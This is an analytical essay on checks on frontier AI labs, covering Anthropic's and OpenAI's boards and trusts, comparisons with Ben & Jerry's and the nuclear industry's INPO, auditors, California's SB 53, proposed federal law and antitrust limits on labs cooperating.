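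Anthropic also puts a lot of effort into persuading its own staff. Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026), which summarizes a *Washington Post* article, describes how Amodei leads employees through essays, long memos and twice-monthly talks that they jokingly call "Dario Vision Quests". This effort would be odd if the image were only for customers, so it suggests that the belief inside the company is genuine. It also means that employees who share the belief are not judging it independently, much as subordinates in Bénabou's model adopt their manager's outlook.

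### What sincerity does to risk

Thompson (2026), in *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, accepts that Anthropic believes in its commitment to safety and thinks this belief makes the company aggressive. In his view, it gives Anthropic license to favor its own business and even to challenge the US government. The research on moral halos gives some support to this view, but it is too weak to show how often such beliefs have this effect.

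A company whose leaders believe what they say is less likely to lie to its customers, as Theranos did to patients about its machine. But sincere leaders can still take dangerous risks. Stockton Rush believed in the Titan enough to pilot it, and LTCM's partners kept much of their own money in the fund. A lab that speeds up on the basis of an inflated estimate of its safety advantage adds the same risk whether or not it believes the estimate.

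Motives matter more for predicting what would make a lab stop. A cynical lab will slow down when speed no longer pays, so fines and liability can influence it. Money presumably has some effect on sincere labs too. *Anthropic was supposed to be a 'safe' alternative to OpenAI* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Amodei admitted in February 2026 that Anthropic struggles to balance safety with profits. But a lab that believes the world is safer when it leads may accept large losses and keep going. To stop it, someone would have to change its leaders' minds with evidence or have the power to overrule them.

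## Boards, trusts and charters as checks from inside

OpenAI and Anthropic both worried that investors would pull them away from their missions, so each gave a small group the power to put the mission ahead of investors' interests. A person or body with this power is a mission guardian. How much such a group can do depends on who appoints its members, what they can block, what information they receive, and who can override them.

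Google DeepMind and xAI have nothing comparable. DeepMind's ethics board never gained lasting control. xAI began as a Nevada benefit corporation but gave up that status in 2024.

### OpenAI's board and the removal of Sam Altman

From 2019, investors could buy stakes in OpenAI's for-profit subsidiaries, but the board of the original non-profit still controlled the whole organization. The directors chose their own successors and could fire the chief executive, and investors could not vote them out. Usually only a non-profit's own directors and the state attorney general can sue over a breach of the directors' duties. According to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, OpenAI capped investors' profits at up to 100 times what they put in and advised them to think of the money as a kind of donation.

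The directors knew surprisingly little about the company, given their power over it. Helen Toner, one of them, said in 2024 that they had learned about ChatGPT's release from Twitter.

On November 17, 2023, four of the six directors removed Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. One of the four was Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, who had written the outside directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of lying to colleagues. The board had a clear legal right to fire him, but people with no vote on the matter reversed the decision within days:

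- More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. Many were waiting to sell shares in a deal that eventually valued OpenAI at $80 billion, nearly three times its value a year earlier.
- Some investors pulled out of share purchases and considered writing OpenAI's value down to zero.
- Microsoft promised jobs to all of OpenAI's staff. It also supplied the company's computing power, and Altman had once told an interviewer that losing Microsoft's servers would effectively paralyze OpenAI's work.

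Altman returned after four days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board. The employees' shares gave them a strong reason to want him back, but many also admired him, and the directors had told them almost nothing about why they removed him. We therefore can't tell from this episode how much of the revolt was about money.

It is also unclear whether the directors were acting to protect safety. Stokel-Walker (2026) notes in *As Anthropic Goes Public* that an independent review attributed their decision to a breakdown in trust, not concerns about safety. Former directors have since testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that Altman misled them (Fortune, 2026). The two explanations overlap, because a board that can't trust its chief executive's word can't supervise safety either.

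### OpenAI since October 2025

In October 2025 OpenAI moved its business into a public benefit corporation. The non-profit, now the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26% of it. The attorneys general of California and Delaware could have opposed the change, but agreed not to on certain conditions. As Stokel-Walker explains, the foundation can appoint and remove every director of the company, and its Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model, even one that meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds. Delaware also required the company's directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns, when deciding safety and security questions.

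These powers are strong on paper, and in one respect they improve on the old arrangement. The 2023 board's main power was to fire Altman, which put the whole company at risk. Stopping one release is a much smaller step, so a committee can do it without the same risk.

The main weakness is that many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so the foundation would often be overruling its own directors. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that it is "hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The attorneys general tried to limit this overlap. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, must stay off the company's board but may attend its meetings and see the same information as its directors. In September 2026 the foundation added Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, on similar terms.

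Altman, or someone he designates, still normally decides whether a model is safe enough to release, after advice from an internal group. To stop a release, the committee has to overrule a decision the company has already made. Kolter told the Associated Press in November 2025 that he could not say whether the committee had ever halted a release, so outsiders cannot tell how often it steps in.

### Anthropic's trust

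Anthropic has been a public benefit corporation from early on. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that this legal form permits directors to weigh the public's interests but does not make them accountable to the public. The company therefore created a trust of five people with no financial stake in Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before selling shares to the public in November, the trust holds a special share that lets it elect and remove four of the board's seven directors.

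The seven co-founders hold another special share, which carries 50.1% of the votes on most other matters and elects the remaining three directors. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that issuing more stock can't dilute this share, and that it lapses only after the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. Public shareholders have the other 49.9% of the votes, so they can't outvote the founders.

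The filing justifies this by calling the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", as quoted in *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters article on KSL. This claim of unusual fitness serves the same purpose as the one Page and Brin made for Google's share structure in 2004.

The trust has less control over the board than its majority of seats suggests. One of its four seats is for a "designated" director. If the trust picks someone for that seat, or removes the director without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse and send the question to an employee vote, according to a TechCrunch report relayed by the Chinese outlet 凤凰网. Daniela Amodei, a co-founder and Anthropic's president, sits on that committee. Stock exchange rules normally require its members to be independent directors, but Anthropic is using an exemption, KSL reports. So the trust can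 fill three seats freely, the founders can fill three, and the employees may decide who fills the last one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

Shortly before the offering, the trust lacked even its nominal majority on the board. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, loops (2026) found that one of the trust's four board seats was vacant, which left three directors on each side, and that the chief executive broke ties.

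The trust also has no authority over daily management or strategy under the filing, as Popular AI notes in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026). A *Wall Street Journal* article in Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) says that the trust can block important decisions, but under terms that Anthropic had not disclosed. Kevin Frazier, a law professor, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit rule requiring the board to decide whether to release a dangerous model.

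| | OpenAI's board before October 2025 | OpenAI Foundation since then | Anthropic's trust after the share offering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the members | The directors | The directors | The trustees; Anthropic's board picked the first five |
| What they can block | Almost anything, in law | Any release, through the safety committee | No release directly; they elect most of the board |
| What they get to know | What executives told them | The committee's chair sees what the company's board sees | Not clear, as the trust agreement is unpublished |
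| Who can override them | Nobody in law; staff and Microsoft in fact | Nobody in law, though attorneys general can enforce the conditions | Employees, for one seat; possibly a large majority of stockholders |

The trust's legal terms also favor leniency. Anthropic's lawyers said in 2023 that the company and large, long-standing groups of its stockholders could sue the trustees. As *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* observes, stockholders might sue trustees who cost them money but are unlikely to sue those who allow the release of a profitable, unsafe product.

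### Amoral drift

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales use the term "amoral drift" for the way public companies shed their social commitments over time, even when most shareholders would rather keep them. Suppose a bidder plans to raise a company's profits by letting it pollute. A shareholder would give up $50,000 to prevent this, but would earn $1,000 by accepting the bid. If the shareholder's decision has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of settling the outcome, refusing is worth just $5, so the shareholder accepts. Others reason the same way, and the bid succeeds. Directors who foresee this adopt the polluting strategy themselves to keep the bidder away.

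Nobody can take over Anthropic while its founders hold 50.1% of the votes. But the *Harvard Law Review* chapter argues that OpenAI and Anthropic defended themselves against the wrong people. It uses the term "superstakeholders" for employees and suppliers who hold large stakes in a company's future profits. They gain from profitable risks as shareholders do, but unlike shareholders, they can cripple the company by leaving or by cutting off its computing power.

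The chapter describes Altman's return as a victory for superstakeholders, but admits that this is speculation. If it is right, Anthropic's share offering has not removed the danger. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that several suppliers bought stock alongside the public, including Google (about $10 billion) and Broadcom (about $1 billion). Employees now have a formal vote on the trust's designated director. Their wealth depends on the share price, which would probably fall if the board stopped a major release. They may still vote for caution, since many AI employees signed the July letter asking for help to slow development down. Nobody has yet seen whether employees put caution or their wealth first when the two conflict.

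### Ben & Jerry's

Critics of mission guardians usually say they do too little, because the company needs investors' money. Fried and Reiter (2026) argue in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk* that guardians can also do too much. Their main example is the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry’s.

Unilever, a consumer goods company, bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000 and agreed to leave it an independent board, whose members mostly chose their own successors. The board could override Unilever to protect the brand's "social mission" and integrity, while Unilever controlled operations and finance. The two sides settled their disagreements in private for about 20 years. In July 2021 Unilever objected when the board, chaired by Anuradha Mittal, insisted on announcing that Ben & Jerry's would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract. The board wanted to stop sales in the occupied territories.

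Several American states sold their Unilever securities, customers boycotted both companies, and the board and Unilever ended up in court. In 2022 Unilever bypassed the board and gave the licensee what it needed to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories permanently, which left the board with no power to decide the question. Fried and Reiter call this "double trouble" because the board hurt investors and got the opposite of what it wanted.

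They think the same thing happened at OpenAI. The directors nearly wiped out the investors, Altman returned with more power, and some of the most safety-minded researchers later left to start possible competitors. Anthropic has avoided such a crisis, perhaps because a large majority of its stockholders can fire the trustees, a mechanism Fried and Reiter call a kill switch. They add that the kill switch also makes the trustees less able to protect the public. Loops could not find the mechanism in Anthropic's certificate of incorporation and infers that it must be in the unpublished trust agreement. Fried and Reiter wrote six months before the offering. If the mechanism counts votes the way other shareholder votes are now counted, investors can't use it without the founders' votes.

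The argument has some weak points. Fried and Reiter have found only three companies of this kind, and investors could remove the guardians at one of them. They note that Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value during the dispute, but its shares also fell sharply in January 2022 over its failed £50 billion bid for a healthcare business. Fried has been an expert witness in an arbitration related to one of the disputes they discuss.

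Both boards lost their fights. Unilever bypassed the Ben & Jerry's board through a sale, and pressure from staff and Microsoft overcame the OpenAI board. These outcomes fit the view that the boards had too little power at least as well as the view that they had too much. *Social Mission Impossible* (2024) argues that the Ben & Jerry's board had too little, because the company's structure exposed its mission to an unchecked parent company with different motives. Evidence that strong guardians endanger their own cause would have to come from a case where they got their way and the cause suffered.

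Defenders can also argue that ordinary boards fire chief executives they distrust, and that AI differs from ice cream. Fried and Reiter accept the second point. They agree that AI could threaten humanity, that governments have trouble regulating it, and that society might benefit from guardians inside the labs. But they expect few companies to adopt guardians voluntarily, and they think guardians at only one or two labs would do little good, because other labs would take the business those labs refused.

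### Foundation-owned firms

Companies controlled by foundations, which are common in Denmark, are better documented. The Novo Nordisk Foundation holds about 28% of the shares in Novo Nordisk, the maker of Ozempic, but about 77% of the votes. In 2018, Steen Thomsen and colleagues compared foundation-controlled Danish companies with others and found that the foundation-controlled ones replaced managers less often, borrowed less and survived longer. Founders tend to give foundations companies that are already doing well, which could explain part of the difference.

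Such a foundation can impose its decisions on the company. In October 2025, after Novo Nordisk's shares had fallen by more than half, the company's chair and six other directors announced that they would leave because they disagreed with the foundation about how much of the board to replace. The foundation's chair took over as chair of the company.

But that dispute was about how to restore the company's business, which other investors wanted too. Fried and Reiter think Novo Nordisk and Hershey, the chocolate company that a charitable trust controls, avoid severe conflicts because their foundations' missions fit well with making money. An AI lab's guardians may have to give up a great deal of profit, and foundation-owned firms provide little evidence about whether they would.

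The research suggests how to design a guardian. According to the *Harvard Law Review* chapter, some separation between a foundation's directors and the company's managers helps keep the mission intact. This finding counts against OpenAI's overlapping boards. Other studies found that foundation-owned firms do well when the foundation's directors feel like owners. Anthropic's trustees serve one-year terms, which seems to make that feeling harder to develop. Danish foundations also answer to a public authority, whereas Anthropic's trustees elect each other.

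### Guardians who share the belief

All of these structures protect a mission against people who care more about money. They help much less if a lab sincerely pursues its mission but is wrong about itself. Suppose Anthropic's leaders want to speed up because they overestimate how much safer their lab is than OpenAI. A trustee who joined because Anthropic seemed the most responsible lab will probably find their reasoning convincing. Frazier calls the choice of trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals", but even trustees of excellent character can share the leaders' mistake.

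A few trustees who share the leaders' belief are enough to disable the check. Suppose five trustees vote on whether to stop a dangerous decision. Each independent trustee has a 70% chance of recognizing the danger, and those who share the belief never recognize it.

| Trustees who share the belief | Chance that a majority votes to stop |
|---|---|
| 0 | 84% |
| 1 | 65% |
| 2 | 34% |
| 3 | 0% |

With two believers, the other three trustees must all be right. The real effect would be smaller if believers sometimes changed their minds, and larger if the independent trustees relied on the same briefings from management.

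Directors can be devoted to the mission without believing in the firm, though, and OpenAI's 2023 board is the best example. A few weeks before the crisis, Toner had co-written a paper that compared OpenAI's conduct unfavorably with Anthropic's. The employees' letter accused the directors of saying that the company's destruction "would be consistent with the mission". The board also approached Anthropic about a merger. These directors believed the work was important but did not think OpenAI had to be the one to do it. The staff found this outrageous, but it is a desirable attitude in a director or trustee who may have to stop a lab from overrating itself. A lab could look for this attitude by asking candidates when they would prefer a rival to lead.

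Anthropic's current trustees may be less attached to its beliefs than the first ones, most of whom had ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible. Lichtenberg lists a global health executive, the head of a national security think tank, a Harvard physicist and Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Such trustees are probably more willing to doubt that Anthropic is special, but they are less able to check a technical claim that a model is safe. Few people can do that. Christiano, for example, led alignment research at OpenAI, became one of Anthropic's first trustees and later joined OpenAI's foundation.

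### Possible remedies

The most direct way to counter shared belief on a board is to have outsiders appoint some of the directors. Comsat, the American satellite company founded in 1963, set a precedent by having the president appoint three of its fifteen directors. Three can't outvote twelve, but they can see documents and put objections on record. The difficulty is choosing who appoints them. After its fight with the Pentagon, Anthropic would reasonably fear that the White House might use such seats to punish it, so it would be safer to divide the appointments among several bodies, such as a state attorney general and a scientific academy.

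Directors and trustees also need to hear from safety staff directly, not just through executives. OpenAI's directors learned much of what they knew in 2023 from one colleague's memo. Regular private meetings with safety staff would give directors more sources and make it harder for managers to ignore bad news. Bénabou recommends protecting dissenters in advance for the same reason. But this helps only if some staff have doubts of their own.

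The *Harvard Law Review* chapter suggests changing what superstakeholders want. A lab could give employees more shares if it met safety targets, or issue bonds that it would not have to repay if it kept to its social goals. The chapter concedes that safety is hard to measure and that some dangers would appear long after a typical three-year award had paid out. Pay incentives also don't prevent people from making sincere mistakes.

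Stopping rules fixed in advance are promising because people can agree to a limit before they have a particular launch to defend. *AI Governance*, an essay by the investment firm Variant, recommends giving guardians the power to block a release that crosses a defined risk threshold, in terms clear enough for a court to enforce. A right to be consulted is not enough, since a board can listen and go ahead anyway. People who believe their company is uniquely important may still set the threshold too high, so outsiders should help to write it. The company must also be unable to change the rule on its own, the way Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause.

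Variant adds that a veto is worth little if the company can remove the people who hold it. Unilever spun off its ice cream business as Magnum in 2025. That December, Ben & Jerry's adopted new governance rules, including a nine-year limit on board service, which ended Mittal's time as chair.

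## Inspectors, auditors and laws as checks from outside

Unilever could get around the Ben & Jerry's board because it owned the company. Inspectors are harder to get around when the firm neither appoints nor controls them. American electric utilities created a body of inspectors for themselves in 1979, months after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down.

### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

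The utilities called it the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and every utility with a nuclear plant joined. Its first chief executive, Eugene Wilkinson, had been the first captain of Rickover's *Nautilus*. Every two years or so, INPO sends a team to each plant to watch people at work and look for weaknesses. The team compares the plant with the industry's best practice rather than the legal minimum. It includes experienced staff on loan from other utilities, so the plant's managers can't easily dismiss its findings as coming from people who don't understand reactors.

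INPO grades each plant from 1 (the best) to 5. It doesn't publish the grades, but at a yearly meeting the utilities' chief executives learn how their plants compare. If a fault persists, INPO takes it to the utility's board. According to slides published by CSIS, a Washington think tank, its pressure can lead to a shutdown or a change of leadership. Some members resisted INPO in its first five years, until a review by senior executives gave it more authority.

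The grades also affect what a utility pays for insurance. Devanney, who blogs about nuclear power, writes that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. He also notes that the Price-Anderson Act requires the owners of every reactor to help pay for a serious accident at anyone else's. He thinks the utilities founded INPO because Three Mile Island made them notice this "suicide pact". That probably overstates the law's role, because in 1979 it capped contributions at $5 million per reactor. The utilities had more to fear from public opinion, since a second accident anywhere might have closed all their plants. The political scientist Joseph Rees called his 1994 book about INPO *Hostages of Each Other*.

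*Nuclear Regulation*, a 1991 report by GAO, Congress's auditors, pointed out that INPO has no legal authority over utilities. The federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), has that authority and can close a plant. The NRC could read INPO's evaluations, but GAO found no evidence that it relied on them in place of its own inspections.

The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows why a regulator's backing mattered to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), an industry body. INPO criticized the plant's management for years without much effect. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty in the control room. INPO then sent the board of the owner, Philadelphia Electric, a harsh assessment of its management, and the company's two most senior executives soon left.

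### Whether INPO made reactors safer

American reactors have run much better since INPO began. In 1980 they produced about 56% of the electricity they could have produced at full power all year, and since the early 2000s that share has been roughly 90%. Emergency shutdowns fell from several per reactor each year to less than one. These figures measure reliability more directly than safety, but no American power reactor has melted down since Three Mile Island.

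It is hard to say how much of this INPO caused, because every utility joined at once, leaving no American plants outside it for comparison. In the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth*, Place, an INPO executive, gives the utilities most of the credit. The NRC also tightened its rules on training, control rooms and emergency planning after the accident. Later, many states deregulated electricity, which let owners keep the profit from every extra hour of operation. The economists Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram estimated in 2012 that deregulation and the mergers that came with it had raised reactors' performance by about 10%.

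INPO and the NRC have also missed serious faults. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. Inspectors from both bodies had visited the plant during the years the hole was growing.

The NRC hasn't always been a strict regulator either. POGO's *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), a report by a watchdog group, quotes an NRC official who complained in 1987 that the commission had "essentially left it to the nuclear industry to regulate itself". The NRC has delegated some oversight of training to INPO. E&E News' *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* reports that the NRC now plans fewer inspections, on the grounds that the industry's own safety culture is very strong. NASA made a similar inference from its past success. The nuclear industry built its safety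 culture while the NRC was inspecting it, so its record can't show how it would behave with less inspection.

### What the labs lack

Like the utilities, AI labs are exposed to each other's failures to some extent, because a catastrophe at one lab would probably bring restrictions on all of them. But they lack most of the other conditions that support INPO. No law makes them pay for each other's accidents, they do not depend on a common insurer that charges more for bad safety grades, and no regulator licenses their models. They also compete much more directly. Most utilities in 1979 had a local monopoly and lost nothing by teaching each other, whereas an inspector on loan from OpenAI would see Anthropic's trade secrets.

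The labs' nearest equivalent to INPO is the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit through which Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and others share some safety information. It does not send inspectors to its members.

The oil industry has tried to copy INPO without all the conditions that support it. After the Deepwater Horizon spill in 2010, the presidential commission on the disaster considered proposing a similar body for offshore drilling to supplement strong federal regulation, according to Claims Journal (2010). The commission later advised the industry to keep the new body separate from its lobbying group, the American Petroleum Institute, but the industry set up its Center for Offshore Safety inside the institute. INPO does no lobbying, so it has less reason to play down bad news.

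### Checks on AI labs now

Most of the outside checks on AI labs are voluntary, and the strongest one is only a proposal.

| Check | Status in December 2026 | Who pays | What outsiders see | Can a finding stop a release or training run? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditors under the White House accord | Voluntary; labs are to hire them by December 31 | Presumably the labs | Whether safety controls work | Only if the lab agrees |
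| Embedded evaluators | Voluntary; working at Anthropic | Amodei's pledge names no payer | Training, safety practices and incidents | Only if the lab agrees |
| Government testing | Voluntary | The government | Models, up to 30 days before release | Only if the lab agrees |
| California's SB 53 | Law since January 2026 | Labs pay to comply, the state to enforce | Safety policies, risk summaries and serious incidents | No, but the state can seek fines |
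| Amodei's outline | Proposal | Not settled | Internal models as well as released ones | Yes, both |

President Trump and leaders of six companies signed the White House accord on September 29. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers that a company should have: safety controls, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor who assesses whether they work, and an independent board committee that hears from the other three layers. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Amodei signed it but stressed that it was only "a start", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026).

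The accord mainly addresses what researchers who study charities call moral naivety, the belief that good people need no supervision. But the labs write the standards that the auditors apply, so a lab that thinks too well of itself could write standards it already meets, and an honest auditor would pass it. The labs must hire auditors by December 31 but do not need minimum standards until January 31. The auditors also have no set deadline for finishing, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026).

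Evaluators embedded in a lab would see more than auditors do. In September Amodei proposed that every frontier lab give outsiders "ongoing, employee-like access", so that they could examine how the lab trains its models, report incidents and check whether it keeps its commitments. He gave METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, as an example. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic has since begun working with embedded evaluators.

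This could help against collective denial, because the evaluators may see bad news before managers have agreed on how to explain it. It helps less against Vaughan's normalization of deviance, since people who spend months in an office tend to come to see its practices as normal.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) doubts that the evaluators could stay independent. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. He argues that evaluators who earn a fifth of what the lab's staff earn will eventually apply to join them, and that matching the staff's salaries would make evaluators dependent on the lab's own funders. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron while earning large consulting fees from it. He also quotes the blogger SE Gyges, who says Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it.

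INPO's example weakens the point about careers, since its teams include people who return to industry jobs. But they inspect other companies' plants, and the NRC can act if a utility ignores the inspectors. Amodei compares his evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside large banks, but banks can't send their supervisors away. Supervisors can also fail to use their legal powers. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 open warnings from the Federal Reserve, about three times as many as similar banks had.

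The US government also tests models. ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) describes voluntary evaluations by a small federal agency, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Under a framework agreed in August, labs may submit a model up to 30 days before release (Goryachev, 2026, *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary*). Labs can decline to take part, so it is not surprising that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the June executive order behind the framework (Fortune, 2026). Labs don't choose or pay the testers, so when a lab claims to be safer than its rivals, these tests are a better check than an audit it has bought. But the tests don't give the government power to stop a release. Export controls took two of Anthropic's models offline last summer, which showed that the government could find that power elsewhere, but those controls were not designed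 for judging safety.

### SB 53 and whistleblowers

California's SB 53 is the main binding law among these checks. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025. It covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its strictest requirements apply to those with over $500 million in yearly revenue. They must publish a safety framework and follow it, report serious incidents to the state within 15 days (24 hours if people are in imminent danger), and send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The state can seek fines of up to $1 million per violation.

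A lab may loosen its framework, but it has to publish the change and its reasons within 30 days. This makes it harder to quietly drop a commitment just as it starts to constrain the lab. But the law doesn't set how strict the framework must be, and a million-dollar fine is small for the leading labs. The threshold of 10^26 operations may also fail to cover powerful models as developers learn to train them with less computation.

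SB 53 also protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents. A lab can't punish them for telling the authorities that its work poses a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or that it has broken the law. Large labs must also offer an anonymous internal channel for complaints and report back on what they do about each one. OceanGate's director of marine operations relied on a federal agency that never started its investigation. Under SB 53, an employee can take the lab to court and, if they win, have it pay their legal fees.

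These rules help against self-censorship, one of Janis's symptoms of groupthink. Their main limit is that they cover only people with particular jobs, and help only if those people have noticed a danger. An employee who shares the lab's belief that it is uniquely careful will see no danger to report.

### Amodei's outline for a law

Amodei's November essay calls for a federal law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that builds better AI, and a way to control the pace of frontier development. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, explains how they would work. Labs would have to assess a model when they start training it or using it internally, since it can do damage or be stolen before release. A government agency, or testers it licenses, would examine frontier models for dangers such as help with biological weapons or loss of control. The government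 could then block a release or even a training run.

Amodei wants an agency to pace frontier AI development by stopping models that reach a given level of capability without matching safeguards. He prefers this to a cap on computing power because it rewards labs for making their models safer. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that labs would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. Anthropic already waits 14 days.

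Of these checks, only a legally required waiting period would directly address labs' argument that it is better for them to build AI than for others to. A lab would have less reason to speed up if the law held its rivals back too, whatever it thought of them. The waiting period would also give researchers longer to work on safety with each generation of AI. But an American law would not bind Chinese developers, so Amodei also wants coordination with China and continued controls on chip exports.

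OpenAI published its own essay the same day, asking labs to share limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Parekh points out that the essay doesn't specify a role for government or a means of enforcement. Congress has passed neither company's plan. Democrats will control both chambers from January, but a bill would normally need Trump's signature, and he has dismissed talk of AI's risks to humanity as a "HOAX".

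### Why antitrust law gets in the way

Labs could also agree among themselves to slow down, but antitrust law makes this risky. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. If OpenAI and Anthropic promised each other not to train models above some level of capability, a court might treat this as a cartel's agreement to restrict output. People who lost money because of an illegal agreement can sue for three times their losses.

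A safety motive may not be a defense under antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered a National Society of Professional Engineers rule that stopped members from competing on price. The engineers argued that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The court answered that Congress had chosen competition, and that a profession could not defend an agreement by arguing that competition was harmful. Informal encouragement from officials isn't a reliable defense either. The same court rejected that defense from a group of oil companies in 1940. The labs promised in the White House accord to meet regularly and set standards, but they can't assume that this promise protects the agreements they make in those meetings.

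Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, lists several kinds of cooperation, including joint testing, sharing incident reports, common standards and a coordinated pause. The legal risk is probably small for sharing incident reports and greatest for a pause. But Felstead argues that the possibility of a lawsuit can deter labs from even lawful cooperation. In 2024 Anthropic asked the government for guidance on what it would allow. Late that year, the antitrust agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors.

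Felstead proposes clearer guidance and new laws modeled on existing ones for information sharing and joint research. Under a 1984 law, for example, companies that register a joint research project face ordinary rather than triple damages, and courts must weigh the project's benefits. The Justice Department can also review a plan in advance and say whether it intends to sue. Congress would need to define any exemption for AI safety narrowly, since labs might otherwise use it to keep out newcomers.

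A legal limit on training would avoid most of the antitrust problem, because labs that obey a law are not conspiring with each other. Labs may also campaign for that law together, because the Supreme Court has held that antitrust law generally allows competitors to lobby jointly, even for rules that would hurt other companies.

### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when a regulator serves the industry it oversees instead of the public. David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan obvious "regulatory capture". He argued that large labs can absorb the fixed costs of testing and audits, but that this would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use.

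Karpf, who wants more regulation, makes a similar charge. He accepts that Amodei means what he says, but thinks Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, partly because they would require rivals to adopt practices it already has. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, calls Trump a fool for opposing regulation but warns against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press that talk of existential risk also distracts from present dangers, such as AI in weapons.

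Anthropic told the Associated Press in reply that it has called for regulation for several years. In his October reply to Calvin, which Mowshowitz reprints, Amodei added that Anthropic had argued for a stronger version of SB 53 than the one that passed, when supporting it was politically dangerous. His November outline would also let the government stop Anthropic's own training runs and would not shield labs from lawsuits. Sacks's point about small models seems mostly wrong for a law limited to frontier models. It would be stronger if Congress extended the rules to smaller models, which safety advocates also worry about because people can download them and remove their safeguards.

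The critics' best evidence is the draft bill that leaked in October. It would have overridden significant parts of state law, and Calvin thought some of its language was meant to prevent states from blocking dangerous AI. By the end of November, Amodei wanted federal law mainly to set minimum standards that states could exceed in most areas. He may have been responding to his critics or to the Democrats' recent win in Congress.

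A lab that believes in its own virtue can also write self-serving rules unintentionally, by defining safety as whatever it already does. Under Amodei's plan, a lab could keep training more capable models as long as its safeguards kept up. A lab that overrates its safeguards will expect to pass, so it will sincerely believe the rule is strict. How strict the rule is in practice depends on who judges the safeguards.

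### What makes a check hard to capture

The best evidence on who should choose and pay auditors comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran a two-year experiment with 473 plants and published the results in 2013. When plants hired their own auditors, the auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particles in smoke, when the true figure was 59%. For a random group of plants, the researchers had auditors assigned at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund, and sent other people to repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to pass a plant that broke the limit, and the plants then polluted less.

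The experiment strongly suggests that labs should not choose their own auditors, although it changed several things at once and smoke is easier to measure than the safety of an AI model. A regulator could charge every frontier lab a fee, assign auditors from a common pool and have a second team repeat some of the tests. INPO shows that an industry can pay for strict inspections as long as no company picks its own inspectors and every company suffers from the others' accidents.

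Published standards also help, as they did with telephone equipment, because companies and outsiders can then see whether a regulator treats everyone alike. AI has no equally clear standards yet. Pachocki proposed one based on pretraining loss, and the objections to it show how easily a lab might satisfy a measure without being safe.

Publishing inspection results is harder to get right. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) keeps its reports confidential so that plants will speak openly about their mistakes, and AI labs also have secrets that could help attackers. But the public can't tell whether a secret inspection was any good. A compromise would be to give a regulator the full report and publish a summary that the lab can't edit. INPO makes its reports available to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in a similar way.

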